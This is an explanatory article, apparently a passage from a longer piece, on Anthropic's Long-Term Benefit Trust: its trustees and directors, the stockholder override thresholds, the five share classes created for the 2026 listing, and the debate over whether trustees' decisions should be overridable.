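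The attorney general probably has no role in the trust, because a trust that also serves stockholders' financial interests is not normally a charity. The drafters do not mention the attorney general. Morley and colleagues rely instead on Delaware's purpose-trust statute. The attorneys general of Delaware and California keep their general powers over the company, but neither has an agreement with Anthropic like the ones OpenAI made in 2025.

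The listing made it easier for small stockholders to sue the directors for balancing the company's aims badly. Suing used to require a 2% stake, which was worth about $22 billion at the offer price. It now requires $2 million in stock, or about 24,100 shares at $83.

### Trustees and directors since 2023

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and months later the trust still hadn't replaced either of them. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

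By October 2026, only Shah, who chairs the trust, remained from the original group. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined. The fifth seat was empty. *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post from Parallax, lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, as a trustee in mid-2026, but he had left by October.

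The prospectus says that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of the four is known mainly for AI safety work. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trust has also been slow to elect directors:

| Director | Background | When the choice became public |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Head of the software company Confluent | May 2024 |
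| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 |

Parallax counts Narasimhan as the trust's fourth director but names only these three. The director it leaves out is probably Chris Liddell, a former White House official who serves with Narasimhan on the board's safety and risk committee.

The trust was supposed to choose its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Kreps until the following May. AI Lab Watch calculated from the certificate that the trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024. The trust's directors became a majority in April 2026, about 17 months later.

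The delay may have mattered because in February 2026, seven weeks before the trust's directors became a majority, the board approved the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause. The trust could have had its majority in place long before the vote, though its directors might have voted for the change anyway and the trustees may have supported it.

There is no known case of the trust publicly opposing the company.

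### How stockholders could overrule the trust before the listing

The drafters described three ways to change the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and justified it by saying that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting.

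The company did not say how large the majority had to be. AI Lab Watch found out by obtaining the certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. The required votes rose in November 2025, a year after the trust's powers had fully phased in, and stockholders could meet the requirement in either of two ways:

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 until the new certificate |
|---|---|---|
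| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
| One combined vote | 75% of all the votes | 85% of all the votes |

Outside investors usually receive preferred stock, and some of the earliest received Series A. The combined vote excluded the trust's shares.

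If the seven founders held equal amounts of stock, four of them could approve a change on their group's behalf under the earlier rule. The later rule required six, so any two founders could stop the group from approving a change. In the combined vote, investors with 85% of the votes could pass a change even if all the founders objected.

AI Lab Watch had first feared that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions, could together form the majority. The certificate reduced that risk by not counting non-voting preferred stock. Lichtenberg reports that, after the listing, Amazon and Google are among the holders of a class of shares that normally has no votes.

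Stockholders also needed at least 75% of the directors to approve any amendment to the trust's rights in the certificate. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so at least two of the three elected by the trust would have had to vote against the trust. On a board of seven, it meant six directors, including at least three of the trust's four.

The certificate is only one of the documents that create the arrangement. The rules for the trustees are in the trust agreement, which AI Lab Watch had not been able to see. AI Lab Watch could not rule out that stockholders could amend this agreement without the board's consent. If so, they might have been able to change the trustees' duties without changing the trust's share.

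### Five classes of shares

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a new structure for the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
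|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters while Class F exists | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
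| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the Class F vote stays at 50.1% no matter how many shares they give away or how many new ones Anthropic issues.

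Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can normally decide, though some decisions require more. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary stockholders in effect decide. For instance, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too.

#### Who can overrule the trust now

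Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares apparently exist for this purpose, since Popular AI describes them as voting on "specified protections". If so, an override requires both the founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E shares. Mowshowitz's summary does not give the majority needed among the employees. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, says only that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment.

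If that is right, the listing moved the override from the investors to Anthropic's employees. Under the old certificate, a fund could in principle have worked towards 85% of the votes by buying shares. It can no longer do that by buying Class A shares.

The board must also propose any change to the certificate. If all seven directors vote, four must be in favour, so the founders would need at least one of the trust's directors. They would need three of the trust's directors if the new certificate kept the 75% rule. A change to the trust agreement alone might not need the board.

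The trust can also lose its position in other ways. According to a Reuters report on KSL's site, the prospectus allows for the possibility that someone without the trust's duties obtains the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but these leave a lot of room for interpretation, and a new holder with other aims could choose most of the directors.

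Because a single stockholder, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She therefore helps select candidates for the board that is supposed to supervise her, though the trust keeps the final say on four seats.

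### When the founders leave

The process of ending the founders' special vote starts once five of them have left, because the Class F share stays in effect while at least three remain.

Suppose the fifth founder leaves on 1 January 2032. If there are still only two founders on 31 March, 90 days later, a 450-day transition begins. It ends on 24 June 2033, when Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing. The founders would have had almost 18 months' notice that they were losing control. Dissolving the founders' company can also end the arrangement.

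The share apparently keeps its 50.1% during the transition. If the usual voting rule still applies, the last two founders can use it when they agree, and the Class A stockholders decide when the founders do not agree.

| | While at least three founders remain | After the buyback |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | The trust | The trust |
| The other three directors | The founders | Class A stockholders |
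| General stockholder votes | The founders | Class A stockholders |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and employees, according to Mowshowitz | Depends on the remaining conditions for amending Class T |

Once the Class F share is gone, the board also becomes staggered. An investor who bought most of the Class A shares would then need several elections to fill the three seats that the trust does not control, and even then could not elect a majority.

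Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Libnanews describes a buyback of the founders' share but not of the employees' Class E shares. If the Class E shares also disappear, neither half of the present override survives. If they remain, the employees might keep some power over the trust after the founders have lost theirs.

The trustees of 2033 will matter much more than those of 2026. The founders know why they created the trust and can defend its purpose with their own votes. By 2033, the trustees may be people none of the original five ever met, because trustees choose their successors and only one of the original five remained after three years.

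### Should anyone be able to overrule the trustees?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argued in 2026 that guardians whom investors cannot remove harm both the investors and the mission, and they see Ben & Jerry's as a warning to AI investors. Fortune (2026) reports that they considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust.

They argue that trustees who own no shares lose nothing if their decision halves the company's value, and they don't face election. Investors who expect this will pay less for the shares or invest elsewhere. The company then has less to spend on safety research, and a less careful rival may overtake it. An override that needs a very large majority leaves the trustees alone in ordinary disputes but gives them a reason not to act recklessly. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list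 at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* draws the opposite conclusion from the same stockholder override. If stockholders can remove the trust's powers, they are likely to do so when it does something they dislike. They may never need to, because trustees who know about the override may avoid any decision that would provoke it. The discipline that Fried and Reiter value would then discourage the decisions the trust exists to make, which are the ones that cost stockholders money. AI Lab Watch did not want the trustees to be all-powerful, and accepted that some other group might need a check on them. It objected mainly to Anthropic's secrecy about the terms.

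#### What the cases show

Anthropic's listing suggests that protected guardians do not deter investors. The prospectus warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any stockholder vote, yet the shares sold for more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had first proposed and opened 34% higher on the first day. Ordinary voting shares might have sold for more. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing with several classes of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. But those structures usually protect founders with large shareholdings, so the finding is a poor guide to structures that protect trustees who own no shares.

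The Ben & Jerry's case supports Fried and Reiter's argument more clearly, because the fight hurt the owner and the social mission lost most of its guardians anyway. An agreed override might have settled the dispute sooner, but might also have ended the board's independence years earlier.

OpenAI's staff defeated its board in November 2023 by threatening to resign, so the people guarding a company's commitments can evidently be too weak even when nobody has the formal power to override them. Anthropic's employees could vote against the trust instead of resigning, which would do less damage to the company but be no better for the trustees.

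The trust's history fits both views. The trust has not publicly fought the company, and nobody has publicly tried to overrule it. The trustees might behave this way because they fear an override or because they agree with the founders. A refusal to approve a Risk Report, or the removal of a director whom the founders wanted to keep, would be better evidence.

Fried and Reiter also wrote before the listing, when investors held the override. Suppose that in 2029 releasing a new model would be worth $100 billion to stockholders, and the trust's four directors vote to delay it for safety reasons. If only the outside investors object, they can sell their shares or complain, but they cannot replace the trustees. If the founders object, they can try to persuade the employees to help them overrule the trust. Many employees will own stock that the delay has made less valuable, and they work for the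 founders. But the employees may also include the safety researchers who asked for the delay, and unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, employees could stop the founders by voting no.
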